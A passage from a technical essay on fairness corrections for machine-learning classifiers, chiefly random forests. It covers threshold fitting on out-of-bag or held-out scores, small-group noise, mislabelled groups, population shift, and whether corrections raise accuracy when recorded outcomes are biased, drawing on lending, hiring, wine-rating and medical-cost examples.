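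The school result is imprecise. If Narla tested on a fifth of the records, as with COMPAS, the test set has about 79 pupils, and a gap measured on so few pupils has a standard error of about 0.11. The reversal is too large to dismiss as noise, but the final gap of 0.007 is partly due to luck.

The results for equalized odds also fit this explanation. On the law school data without race as an input, the correction cut the gap in error rates from 0.543 to 0.061 for logistic regression and from 0.518 to 0.016 for boosted trees. For the forest, the gap fell only from 0.524 to 0.472, as expected if the forest made almost no errors on the training data used to fit the correction. Narla doesn't report this test with the correction fitted on held-out data.

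The study has weaknesses beyond having a single author. The uncorrected models use the standard threshold of 0.5, while the corrected ones maximise balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a model gets right. This objective does not account for how rare defaults are. On the Lending Club data, the boosted trees originally predicted default for under 4% of borrowers, and the corrected version predicted it for about 40% in every income band, although only 20% defaulted. The reported losses of accuracy, up to 0.159, therefore combine the effect of the fairness correction with the effect of changing the objective. Narla ran no test to separate the two.

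The two law school evaluations use the same records, so the study covers seven data sources. Counting those records once reduces the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12. One evaluation kept race as an input and the other removed it, so comparing them is an unplanned test of whether a model should have it. Correction reduced the boosted trees' gap from 0.351 to 0.030 with race and from 0.342 to 0.014 without it. For logistic regression, the results were almost identical. The differences are small, and Narla didn't correct a forest that had race as an input.

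### Separate, cross-fitted and out-of-bag scores

The simplest remedy is to keep a separate calibration set out of training and use it only to fit the correction. This leaves fewer records for training the forest, and the calibration set may be too small to give reliable thresholds.

Cross-fitting uses every record both to train the forest and to fit the correction. The developer divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a forest on four, scores the fifth and repeats until every part has scores from a forest that wasn't trained on it. The developer fits the correction on all these scores and then trains a final forest on all the data. This requires training six forests instead of one, and the scores come from forests slightly different from the final one.

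A random forest can supply predictions for fitting the correction with less computation, because every record already has trees that were trained without it. Averaging only those trees gives the record's *out-of-bag* prediction. The developer fits the correction on these predictions and uses the whole forest for new applicants. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) reports that out-of-bag estimates of a forest's error are often at least as good as those from cross-validation.

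The best evidence for fitting a correction on out-of-bag predictions comes from research on calibration. *Random Forest Calibration* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2025) compared out-of-bag predictions with a separate calibration set on 30 data sets. For five of the six calibration methods, out-of-bag predictions gave better accuracy and smaller errors in the probabilities. Results were mixed on a measure that sorts scores into bins and compares the scores in each bin with the actual frequency. The psychiatric study used out-of-bag predictions to choose a decision threshold, which is closer to a fairness correction, but it set only one threshold for everyone.

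Out-of-bag predictions have some drawbacks:

- They average only about a third of the trees. With 100 fully grown trees, a score near 0.5 varies by about 0.08 from one forest to another when 37 trees produce it, compared with 0.05 for the whole forest. Growing more trees reduces both figures.
- They can make a forest look worse than it is. Janitza and Hornung (2018), in *On the overestimation of random forest's out-of-bag error*, found the largest effect with few records, many inputs and equally common outcomes. In a small data set, leaving out one person who repaid tilts the remaining records towards default, which lowers that person's score.
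- They need access to the trees and to the record of which tree trained on what, so a lender that only receives scores can't use them.

If one borrower has several loans in the data, any of these methods has to leave them all out together. Otherwise, the forest's prediction for one loan will be based partly on the borrower's other loans.

Held-out data may be easiest to get for a lender that uses a vendor's forest. Loans the lender made after the vendor finished training are already held out, unless the vendor later retrains on them.

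The correction should also be fitted on the kind of decision it will change. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) corrects forests that select US taxpayers for audit, and notes that Fairlearn guarantees its constraints only on the training data and over the entire set of predictions. The tax authority in that study audits only the 0.644% of taxpayers with the highest scores, so a correction that equalises rates over everyone may do little for the people selected.

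### The second regression

Johnson and colleagues' method needs the same care, because it regresses the outcome on the forest's score, and the score for a training case already depends on that case's outcome. *To Bag is to Prune* (2020) warns that a forest's fitted values on its training data are not useful for judging its predictions on new data.

Suppose accurate scores explain a fifth of the variation in who repays. Regressing repayment on scores for new people then gives a coefficient of 1, while using the training scores from the formula above gives 1.36. If 60% of borrowers repay, the coefficient of 1.36 gives a new applicant with a score of 0.9 a predicted repayment probability of 0.6 + 1.36 × 0.3 = 1.01, which is above the maximum of 1.

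Subtracting the group difference can also introduce an error if the difference is estimated on the training data. In the loan example without the sensitive attribute, the groups' default rates differ by 0.25 and their predictions by 0.17. A forest that had memorised the borrowers would show a difference of 0.632 × 0.25 + 0.368 × 0.17 = 0.22 on the training data. Subtracting 0.22 from new scores that differ by 0.17 leaves a gap of 0.05 in the other direction. Running both regressions on out-of-bag or held-out scores avoids these errors.

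### Small groups

Held-out data remove the bias from memorised records but not the effects of chance. Suppose a lender approves half of a large group and that a group of 30 has exactly the same chance of approval. The standard error of the small group's approval rate is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) = 0.09.

The measured gap will exceed 0.1 about one time in five, even though the lender treats both groups alike. Error rates are even less certain, because each uses only part of the group. If 15 of the 30 would repay and the lender approves 80% of such people, the true positive rate has a standard error of 0.10.

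Chance also affects the correction itself. If the lender chooses a threshold that approves 15 of 30 people, the approval rate among the next 30 will typically differ from 50% by about 13 percentage points. The lender needs about 400 people in the group to estimate its approval rate to within five points with 95% confidence.

With more groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates tends to grow by chance alone. For six groups of 30, all with a 50% chance of approval, the gap would average about 0.23.

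Small groups explain four of the five cases in which Narla's correction failed to narrow a large gap. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American. The gaps of 0.571, 0.714 and 0.857 in the table equal four, five and six sevenths, which suggests that they compare these two groups. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the COMPAS comparison lost only 8 of its 1,235 people. The correction then narrowed the gap for all three models on both COMPAS and Folktables, raising its successes from 9 to 13 of 14 cases. On COMPAS, for example, the forest's gap fell from 0.202 to 0.163.

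Leaving small groups out of the measurement makes it more stable, but it doesn't protect their members, who still face thresholds based on very few records. The calculation above shows that 30 is a low minimum.

*Debiasing classifiers* (Agrawal, Bischl and colleagues, 2020) shows how much results can vary even without tiny groups. The researchers corrected random forests in nine experiments, using three methods and 100 splits into training and test data in each. In nearly all the experiments, fairness on new data varied widely, and many corrected forests were less fair than the originals. This was partly because, in six experiments, the chosen measure of fairness was not one that the equalized-odds correction is designed to equalise. But the researchers also derived a formula for the variance, in which one term is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population. This term is four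 times as large for a group with a 5% share as for one with a 20% share.

Their remedy is to correct only partly, for example by reversing each decision with half the probability used in the full correction. In 12 of the 27 combinations of experiment and method, a partial correction gave fairer results on new data. Another option is to average the thresholds from many random subsamples, as *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) did for a child welfare model.

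### Different results from identical runs

Corrections for equalized odds often use random decisions, so two runs can give different results for the same people. Narla found that results changed between runs even with the random seed fixed for every model. Fairlearn's prediction step had a separate seed, and setting it made the results repeatable.

In the earlier equalized-odds example, the forest approves 100 people in A and refuses another 100. The lender then randomly refuses about 27% of those the forest approved and approves about 7% of those it refused. On average 80 people get loans, but the number typically varies by about five between runs. For a group of 30 with the same mix, the approval rate typically varies by nearly seven percentage points. Fixing the random seed lets an auditor reproduce these decisions, but it doesn't give refused applicants a better reason for them.

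The choice between corrections can also change from run to run. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that, in audits with most group labels available, the selected correction changed 30.4% of the time for forests and 20.1% for logistic regression, because more of the forests' candidate corrections were nearly tied.

### Errors in group labels

A lender may fit its thresholds on records with some wrong group labels. Suppose a random fifth of the labels in the threshold example are wrong. As in the district example, the thresholds that seem to approve half of each group are then 0.56 and 0.44 instead of 0.6 and 0.4.

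| | A approved | B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 62.5% | 37.5% | 25 points |
| Wrong labels in fitting and in decisions | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Wrong labels in fitting only | 55% | 45% | 10 points |
| Correct labels | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Here a flawed correction is still better than none. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, prove a similar result for equalized odds when the labels are wrong in fitting but right in decisions. The correction never widens either error-rate gap if two conditions hold:

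- Among people with the same outcome and true group, the label errors are unrelated to the model's predictions.
- Among people with the same outcome, the two groups' rates of wrong labels add up to no more than 100%.

The limit on wrong labels is loose, but a lender can easily violate the condition on predictions. If it guesses race from addresses and the forest also uses addresses, the errors in the guesses and the predictions are likely to be related. Awasthi and colleagues give examples in which even a moderate violation makes the corrected model less fair than the original. Their proof also ignores sampling error.

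A lender that knows group membership only as a probability can calculate a range for the true gap between groups before deciding what to do. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) tested a method for this on forests that predict voter turnout in six US states. The bounds had the same sign as the true gap and stayed within five percentage points of it. An earlier method gave bounds as wide as −50 to +50 points.

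### When the population changes

Thresholds are fitted to the scores of the people in the data. Suppose the lender expands into a new region and scores in B now run from 0 to 0.6 instead of 0 to 0.8. The threshold of 0.4 then approves 33% of B, while the lender still approves 50% of A. This creates a gap of 17 points, although neither the forest nor the correction has changed. A vendor that retrains the forest can cause the same problem, because the old thresholds no longer match the new scores.

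A change in the population can break one fairness criterion without affecting another. If fewer people in group B repay, but scores are distributed as before among those who repay and among those who default, the group's approval rate changes, which breaks demographic parity. Its true and false positive rates stay the same, so equalized odds still holds.

Narla proposes monitoring the gap with a cumulative sum (CUSUM). Each period, the monitor adds the amount by which the gap exceeds 0.11, and it raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.15 adds 0.04 each period, so it triggers an alert in the third period.

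Narla tested the monitor on a simulated shift that moved each corrected model's gap 60% of the way back to its original size. Of 21 models, the monitor flagged nine within two periods of launch, because their correction had never brought the gap below 0.1. Seven or eight periods into the shift, it flagged five more. It never flagged the other seven, although one of them reached a gap of about 0.13, too late for the total to pass the limit. Since Narla chose the size of the shift, these figures don't show how often corrections lapse in practice.

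A lender can monitor approval rates as soon as it makes decisions, if it has group labels and enough people from each group in every period. True and false positive rates take longer to measure because the lender has to wait for borrowers to repay or default, and it usually doesn't find out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

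## Accuracy on biased and on unbiased outcomes

Correcting a model lowered its accuracy in most of the experiments described so far, but those experiments measured accuracy against the recorded outcome. A correction's real effect on accuracy depends on the true outcome, which is rarely in the data.

### The same records under different truths

An employer trains a random forest on managers' past ratings of applicants as qualified or unqualified. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 are truly qualified. The managers rated group A correctly, but in group B they rated 300 of the 500 qualified applicants (60%) as unqualified. Suppose the model's inputs perfectly separate qualified from unqualified people and also reveal each person's group.

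The forest gives A's qualified applicants a score of 1. B's qualified applicants get 0.4, because only 200 of the 500 have a good rating. Everyone else gets 0. With a threshold of 0.5, the employer selects 500 people from A and nobody from B. These decisions match 90% of the ratings but 75% of the true outcomes, because the employer turns down B's 500 qualified applicants.

If the employer lowers B's threshold to 0.3, it selects B's top 500 as well. Accuracy on the true outcomes rises to 100%, but accuracy on the ratings falls five points to 85%, because 300 of the people it now selects have bad ratings. A test against the ratings would therefore show that the correction reduced accuracy.

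The forest could do this damage only because its inputs revealed the applicants' groups. Without that information, it would have pooled the 1,000 qualified applicants, 700 of whom have good ratings, and predicted 0.7 for each of them. Averaging a group-aware forest's predictions over the two groups also gives 0.7. Either way, the employer would have selected exactly the qualified applicants at a threshold of 0.5.

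The results depend on how many people in B are actually qualified. Suppose only 300 are, and managers again misrecorded 60% of them, leaving 120 with good ratings. Under demographic parity at A's selection rate, the employer must select 500 people from B, including 200 who are unqualified. Equal opportunity compares selection rates only among people with good ratings. The employer selects all of those in A, so it must select all 120 in B. The forest gives these 120 the same scores as the other 180 qualified people, so the employer selects all 300 and no one else from B.

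If the original ratings were right, B has 200 qualified applicants and 300 unqualified applicants who look the same on paper. Both corrections select all 500, which avoids 200 wrongful rejections but adds 300 wrongful selections.

| Truth about group B | No correction | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 qualified, 300 of them misrecorded | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 qualified, 180 of them misrecorded | 85% | 90% | 100% |
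| 200 qualified, ratings right | 90% | 85% | 85% |

The table gives accuracy on the true outcomes. The ratings are identical whether 500 or 200 people are qualified, so the employer cannot determine from the ratings whether correction would raise accuracy by 25 points or lower it by five.

### When a fairness constraint recovers the best rule

In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) worked out when a fairness constraint undoes this kind of bias. They look for the rule that makes the fewest errors on the biased data while satisfying the constraint on that data. The constraint succeeds if that rule is also the most accurate on the true outcomes.

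Their model assumes that the groups are equally qualified. The best possible rule selects the same share of each group, and a share η of people in each group turn out differently from what it predicts. The data on A are accurate, but the data on B may be biased in three ways:

- Some qualified members are missing, and only a share β₊ remain.
- Some unqualified members are missing, and only a share β₋ remain.
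- A share ν of the remaining qualified members appear as unqualified.

If B makes up a share r of the population, equal opportunity recovers the best rule when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν)β₊ − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − η(1 − 2ν)β₊] > 0.

If the first condition fails, rejecting everyone in both groups produces fewer recorded errors than the best rule. If the second fails, selecting everyone does. Under equal opportunity, the employer cannot reject all of B without also rejecting all of A, which would add many recorded errors. The constraint therefore works best when A is large. If B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, both conditions hold however many of B's records are missing or false, as long as some accurate ones remain.

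When nobody is missing, the two conditions reduce to

2rν(1 − η) < 1 − 2η.

In the hiring example, r is 0.5, ν is 0.6 and η is 0, so the left side of the condition is 0.6 and the right side is 1. If η is 0.2, the condition still holds, because the left side is 0.48 and the right side is 0.60. It fails if η is 0.3, when the left side (0.42) exceeds the right (0.40). The best rule would then make 720 recorded errors among the 2,000 applicants, while rejecting everyone would make 700.

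Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. Their proof also shows why the employer can use a separate threshold for B instead of retraining the forest. This kind of bias changes B's scores but keeps them in the same order. If nobody is missing from the data, each of B's recorded scores is 1 − ν times the true one, so in the example a true probability of 0.5 appears as 0.2.

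An employer who knew ν could set B's threshold at 0.2 directly. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) takes a similar approach during training. The developer uses a Bayesian network, a model of which variables influence which, to describe how the bias arose, and trains a classifier to predict the unbiased outcome. Equal opportunity has the practical advantage of not requiring an estimate of ν.

Other corrections recover the best rule in fewer situations. A tick below means that the rule can be recovered, though in some cases only if the noise is low enough.

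| Correction | Qualified people missing | Qualified people misrecorded | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Equalized odds | ✓ | – | – |
| Giving B's recorded successes more weight | ✓ | ✓ | – |

Equalized odds fails when records are false because it relies on B's recorded false positive rate. In the hiring example, 300 of B's 500 qualified applicants are recorded as unqualified, so selecting all 500 appears to include 300 of 800 unqualified applicants, a false positive rate of 37.5%. To match that rate, the employer would have to select about 188 unqualified people from A at random. True accuracy would be 91%, better than with no correction but worse than with equal opportunity.

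Reweighting gives B's recorded successes enough extra weight to make up the same share as in A. In the hiring example, each of the 200 would count four times. Reweighting can fail when some people are missing from the data and others are misrecorded, because the two biases can cancel out in the share of successes. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, managers recorded half of B's qualified members as failures, and two thirds of B's unqualified members are missing. A quarter of B's remaining records are then successes, just as in A, so reweighting changes nothing.

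Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity, but their counterexample depends on people missing from the data. If half of B's 500 qualified applicants are missing, 250 qualified and 500 unqualified people remain. To match A's selection rate of 50%, the employer must select 375 people, which means all 250 qualified people and 125 of the unqualified. Applied to all 1,000 people in B, that rule selects 625, although only 500 are qualified. False records don't cause this problem because they don't change how many people a rule selects. When false records are the only bias, Sharma and Deshpande's conditions for parity reduce to the same inequality as those for equal opportunity, which is why parity works in the hiring example.

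### Where recovery fails

These results depend on the groups being equally qualified. Suppose η is 0.1 and the best rule selects 50% of A but only 30% of B. It then selects 90% of the qualified people in A and 79% of those in B, so it fails equal opportunity even on perfect records, and enforcing the constraint would lower true accuracy. The hiring example with 300 qualified people avoided this problem only because its inputs predicted the truth without error.

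Bias can also build up over repeated reviews. If managers misrecord 60% of B's qualified applicants, and a second round of review misrecords 60% of those still listed as qualified, only 16% keep a good rating. With η at 0.2 and equally large groups, equal opportunity recovers the best rule after one round but not after two. Sharma and Deshpande analyse this and derive limits on how many rounds of bias can occur before a correction stops working.

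The model also assumes that bias affects B's qualified members at random. Managers might instead give incorrect ratings mainly to those with foreign names or unusual careers. The people with good ratings would then not be representative of B's qualified members, and a true positive rate calculated from the ratings would be wrong.

Real scores can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but the model includes only clearly good and clearly bad candidates. Sharma and Deshpande extend the result to arbitrary data by letting the rule abstain on doubtful cases. If it abstains whenever the true probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, they can guarantee recovery only for people outside that range, and an employer would have to leave the others to human judgment. All these results also assume unlimited data.

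### Wine ratings with a known bias

Johnson and colleagues tested their second-regression correction on data to which they had added bias. They used about 6,500 wine quality ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, along with ten measurements of each wine, such as acidity, sugar and pH. Wine colour was the sensitive attribute, and about a quarter of the wines were red. They raised the ratings of a randomly chosen 70% of the white wines by one point, which widened the gap between white and red from 0.24 to 0.94 points.

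They trained a random forest on the raised ratings, with colour among its inputs, and corrected its predictions. They then compared the results with both the raised and the original ratings of wines not used in training. They treated only the forest's score as suspect for the formal estimate, and all the measurements as well for the substantive estimate. The table gives the typical error in points, averaged over 20 repetitions.

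| | Error on raised ratings | Error on original ratings | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear regression, formal | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Linear regression, substantive | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Random forest | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Random forest, formal | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Random forest, substantive | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Method of Calders and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.79 |

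The substantive correction made the forest much less accurate on the raised ratings, where its error rose from 0.73 to 0.83, but more accurate on the original ratings, where its error fell from 0.87 to 0.81. The formal correction barely increased the error on the raised ratings and reduced it nearly as much as the substantive correction did on the original ones. The linear models show the same pattern.

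None of the corrections removes the whole bias. Raising 70% of the white wines by a point lifts the average rating by about 0.5, and the corrections preserve that average, so the predictions, corrected or not, are about half a point too high on average. Subtracting the excess would lower the error on the original ratings from 0.87 to about 0.69 for the uncorrected forest, and from 0.82 and 0.81 to about 0.63 and 0.62 for the corrected versions. The corrected versions would still be more accurate, but this adjustment requires knowing the size of the bias. Giving every wine the average original rating would produce about the same error as the uncorrected forest's 0.87.

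The design also suits the method unusually well, because the researchers chose the wines at random and the bias was therefore unrelated to acidity or sugar. In a linear regression, the coefficient on colour rose by 0.7 and the other coefficients hardly changed. Leaving out the colour term therefore removes the added bias exactly, which Johnson and colleagues admit is trivial. If someone had raised the ratings of sweet white wines only, the coefficient on sugar would have absorbed part of the bias, and the formal correction would have kept that part. Prejudice in lending or hiring is more likely to follow such a pattern than to be random.

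No one knows whether the original ratings were impartial, either. White wines scored 0.24 points higher than reds on average, but 0.14 points lower than reds with the same measurements. Johnson and colleagues claim only that the original ratings are more impartial than the raised ones. Of the two corrections, the substantive estimate has a small lead partly because it sets the gap to zero, which is closer to 0.24 than the formal estimate's 0.62. If the true gap between white and red wines were 0.6, the formal estimate would probably have done better.

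### Varying the kind and amount of bias

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) ran similar tests for yes-or-no predictions. They generated artificial data in which the true outcome was unrelated to group membership, then falsified some of the recorded outcomes to one group's disadvantage. Their fair classifiers all aimed for demographic parity through reweighting or a penalty during training, not through correction after training.

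On the recorded outcomes, the fair classifiers were sometimes less accurate than an ordinary one. On the true outcomes, they were more accurate, and their lead grew as the records became more biased. (The measure of accuracy was F1, which combines precision with the share of positive cases found.)

The researchers then repeated the test on the COMPAS data, treating the recorded rearrests as the truth and adding false records of their own. When they first removed some people so that both groups had the same rearrest rate, the results matched those from the artificial data. When they left the groups' different rates in place, requiring parity lowered accuracy on the original records at first and raised it only once they had added enough bias. This second result is more informative for an employer who suspects both real differences between groups and false records, though rearrests are themselves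 a doubtful measure of reoffending.

Wick and colleagues also tested the effect of missing people by making successful members of the disadvantaged group increasingly rare in the training data, while keeping the share of false records at 20%. The ordinary classifier became unfair to that group. Reweighting and the usual penalty overcompensated and became unfair to the other group, much as enforcing parity meant selecting 625 people in the calculation above. Accuracy fell in both cases, on both the recorded and the true outcomes.

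One classifier avoided this with a penalty on the squared difference between the groups' average predictions, calculated on a large set of unlabelled records from the whole population instead of on the training data. It selected the groups at almost equal rates and was more accurate than the ordinary classifier on both biased and unbiased outcomes. An employer can use the same idea in a post-hoc correction for demographic parity by fitting the thresholds on all its recent applicants, including those it never hired.

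In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026) used real data sets instead of artificial ones. They chose data sets with little discrimination, treated them as fair, and then added bias. To create false records, they subtracted a penalty from the disadvantaged group's numerical scores, added noise and applied the pass mark. On exam grades from 0 to 20, their mildest penalties might take off a point, so only students near the pass mark would fail because of it. This is more realistic than flipping outcomes at random. They also removed members of the disadvantaged group in several ways, such as dropping those with low scores more often.

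Legast and colleagues found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy on test data without the added bias. How well each fairness method worked depended on the type of bias, so a method that works well against false records may do poorly when people are missing from the data. Because they define success as coming closer to the original data, their result applies only where those data are fairer than the biased version.

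### Data with a second, less biased outcome

Lenders and Calders (2023) argue in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions* that simulations are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions. The paper introduced one of the few real data sets with two versions of the outcome. They took existing records of school pupils and asked people to predict how each pupil would do. The predictions serve as the biased outcome and the pupils' actual results as the fairer one. In *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (2022), they describe the people who made the predictions as biased against men.

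A developer can train a model on human predictions of pupils' achievement, as an employer trains one on managers' ratings, and then test it against what the pupils achieved. Legast and colleagues report that in the first experiments, some fairness methods that did well on the biased outcome did worse on the fairer one. This is a useful warning against concluding from the artificial data of Wick and colleagues that true accuracy rises whenever fairness does.

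In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) compared ten fairness methods for neural networks on these data, including a post-hoc method, the group thresholds of Cruz and Hardt. On the human predictions, they found the familiar trade-off, with fairer models being less accurate. They too found that some methods gave worse results on the actual outcomes than on the human predictions.

The data set has only 856 pupils. If a fifth of the pupils form the test set, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about three points, which is as large as many differences between methods. Defrance and colleagues averaged over five random splits, but all five draw on the same pupils. Defrance and colleagues also expect some bias to remain in the actual results, since teachers and schools may treat pupils differently.

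### Hiring data from an audit study

In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious résumés that are alike on average except for a sensitive attribute, and count the replies. Any systematic difference in replies between the groups is then due to the attribute. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses Neumark, Burn and Button's study of age discrimination, in which they sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

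Sariola and colleagues trained random forests and neural networks to predict the callbacks. As a simple correction, they deleted older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, where a false positive is a predicted callback for someone who shouldn't get one. A positive difference means the model favours younger unqualified applicants over older ones.

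Measuring the gap in false positive rates accurately requires knowing who deserved a callback. Suppose a model selects 30 of 100 younger applicants with no recorded callback and 20 of 100 older applicants with none, a gap of 10 points. Now suppose another 20 younger applicants got callbacks only because of their age, and the model selects 15 of them. Those 15 are also false positives, so the rate for younger applicants is really 45 out of 120, or 37.5%. Suppose also that 20 of the 100 older applicants deserved a callback, and the model selects 15 of those 20. Those 15 are not false positives, so the rate for older applicants is really 5 out of 80, or about 6%. The true gap is about 31 points.

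Because the résumés were comparable, the researchers could assume that callback rates would have been equal without discrimination. They used a forest to estimate how much each applicant's chance depended on age, by scoring the same résumé once as young and once as old. They then changed the outcomes they considered most affected, taking callbacks from younger applicants and giving them to older ones until the rates were equal. (The printed procedure picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although the reasoning calls for the largest.)

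The corrected forest seemed to favour older applicants slightly on the recorded callbacks, with a gap of −3.1 points, but on the repaired callbacks it favoured younger ones by 4.2 points. The neural network's gap on the repaired callbacks was 9.5 points, which the paper's summary gives as "≈ 10%". When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the forest's gap was −3.8 points on the recorded callbacks and 13.3 on the repaired ones. An auditor with only the recorded callbacks would have wrongly concluded that younger applicants were at a disadvantage.

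Training the forest on repaired callbacks, as well as testing it on them, reduced its gap from 4.2 to 1.7 points, while its AUC fell by about a point. That comparison favours the repair, because the same procedure produced the training and test outcomes.

The evidence for the 4.2 and 9.5 points is indirect. The audit study shows how much discrimination there was overall, but the outcomes to change were chosen using a forest's estimates. Nobody hired these fictitious applicants or observed their work, so no true outcome exists. The models were also poor, with an AUC of about 0.58 for the forest and 0.59 for the network, where guessing gives 0.5. The forest was right 77.6% of the time, while predicting no callback for anyone would have been right about 84% of the time.

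### Medical costs recorded in place of illness

Sometimes the records are accurate but measure the wrong thing. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied the kind of hospital algorithm described earlier, which chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so checking its predictions against recorded costs would have found little to correct.

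The researchers also had data on the patients' health. At the score that led to automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Among patients with the same number of conditions, spending had been about $1,800 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues reduced the bias by changing what the model predicts. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under a model trained to predict costs, and 26.7% under one trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer, they reduced the measured bias by 84% with an index that combined health and costs. Adjusting the thresholds of a cost model could have brought more Black patients into the programme, but it would still have ranked patients within each group by their predicted costs.

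The count of chronic conditions is a truer outcome, but it may still understate how sick Black patients were. A condition appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, and people with less access to care get fewer diagnoses.

### Whether assuming equality builds in the answer

One objection is that many of these results are circular. Anyone who assumes that two groups are equally qualified and then requires equal selection rates has already assumed that the corrected decisions are closer to the truth. Wick and colleagues raise this objection and concede that their argument "even appears to beg the question".

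They reply that a fair rule can still be inaccurate. If the employer in the hiring example picked 500 members of B at random, the selection would satisfy demographic parity, but its true accuracy would be 75%, the same as with no correction. The correction raises true accuracy to 100% because it uses the forest's ranking within B, which the false ratings left intact. This reply shows that equality alone doesn't guarantee accuracy, but it gives no reason to believe that the groups are equally qualified.

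Blum and Stangl defend the assumption of equality for particular cases, citing evidence that some crimes are about equally common across groups although arrest rates differ greatly. They accept that the assumption may not be realistic everywhere. Evidence about one crime doesn't justify the assumption for loan defaults, so each use of a correction needs its own evidence. Audit studies provide it for callbacks by making the résumés equivalent, but they can't show that the real applicants to a company are equally qualified.

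The assumption also doesn't have to be exactly right. In the hiring example, parity at A's rate improves true accuracy if more than 250 people in B are qualified, which is half the number in A, and reduces it if fewer are. In the COMPAS test without equal rearrest rates, the effect on true accuracy also depended on how much of the recorded difference was false.

Testing a model on its records also assumes that the records are right. Wick and colleagues criticise researchers who cite biased records as the reason for designing a fair model and then ignore that bias when they measure its accuracy. Neither assumption should be the default, and an employer can compare them by how much accuracy would be lost if each were wrong. In the example, parity raises true accuracy from 75% to 100% if the ratings are false and lowers it from 90% to 85% if they are right. If these are the only two possibilities,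 and wrongful selections and rejections are equally bad, parity is the better choice when the chance that the ratings are false exceeds one in six.

The employer could also check the ratings by giving a work trial to 50 randomly chosen applicants from B with a score of 0.4. The people judging the trial would not know the applicants' ratings or group. If the ratings are right, about 20 will prove qualified, and if managers misrecorded the rest as unqualified, all 50 will.
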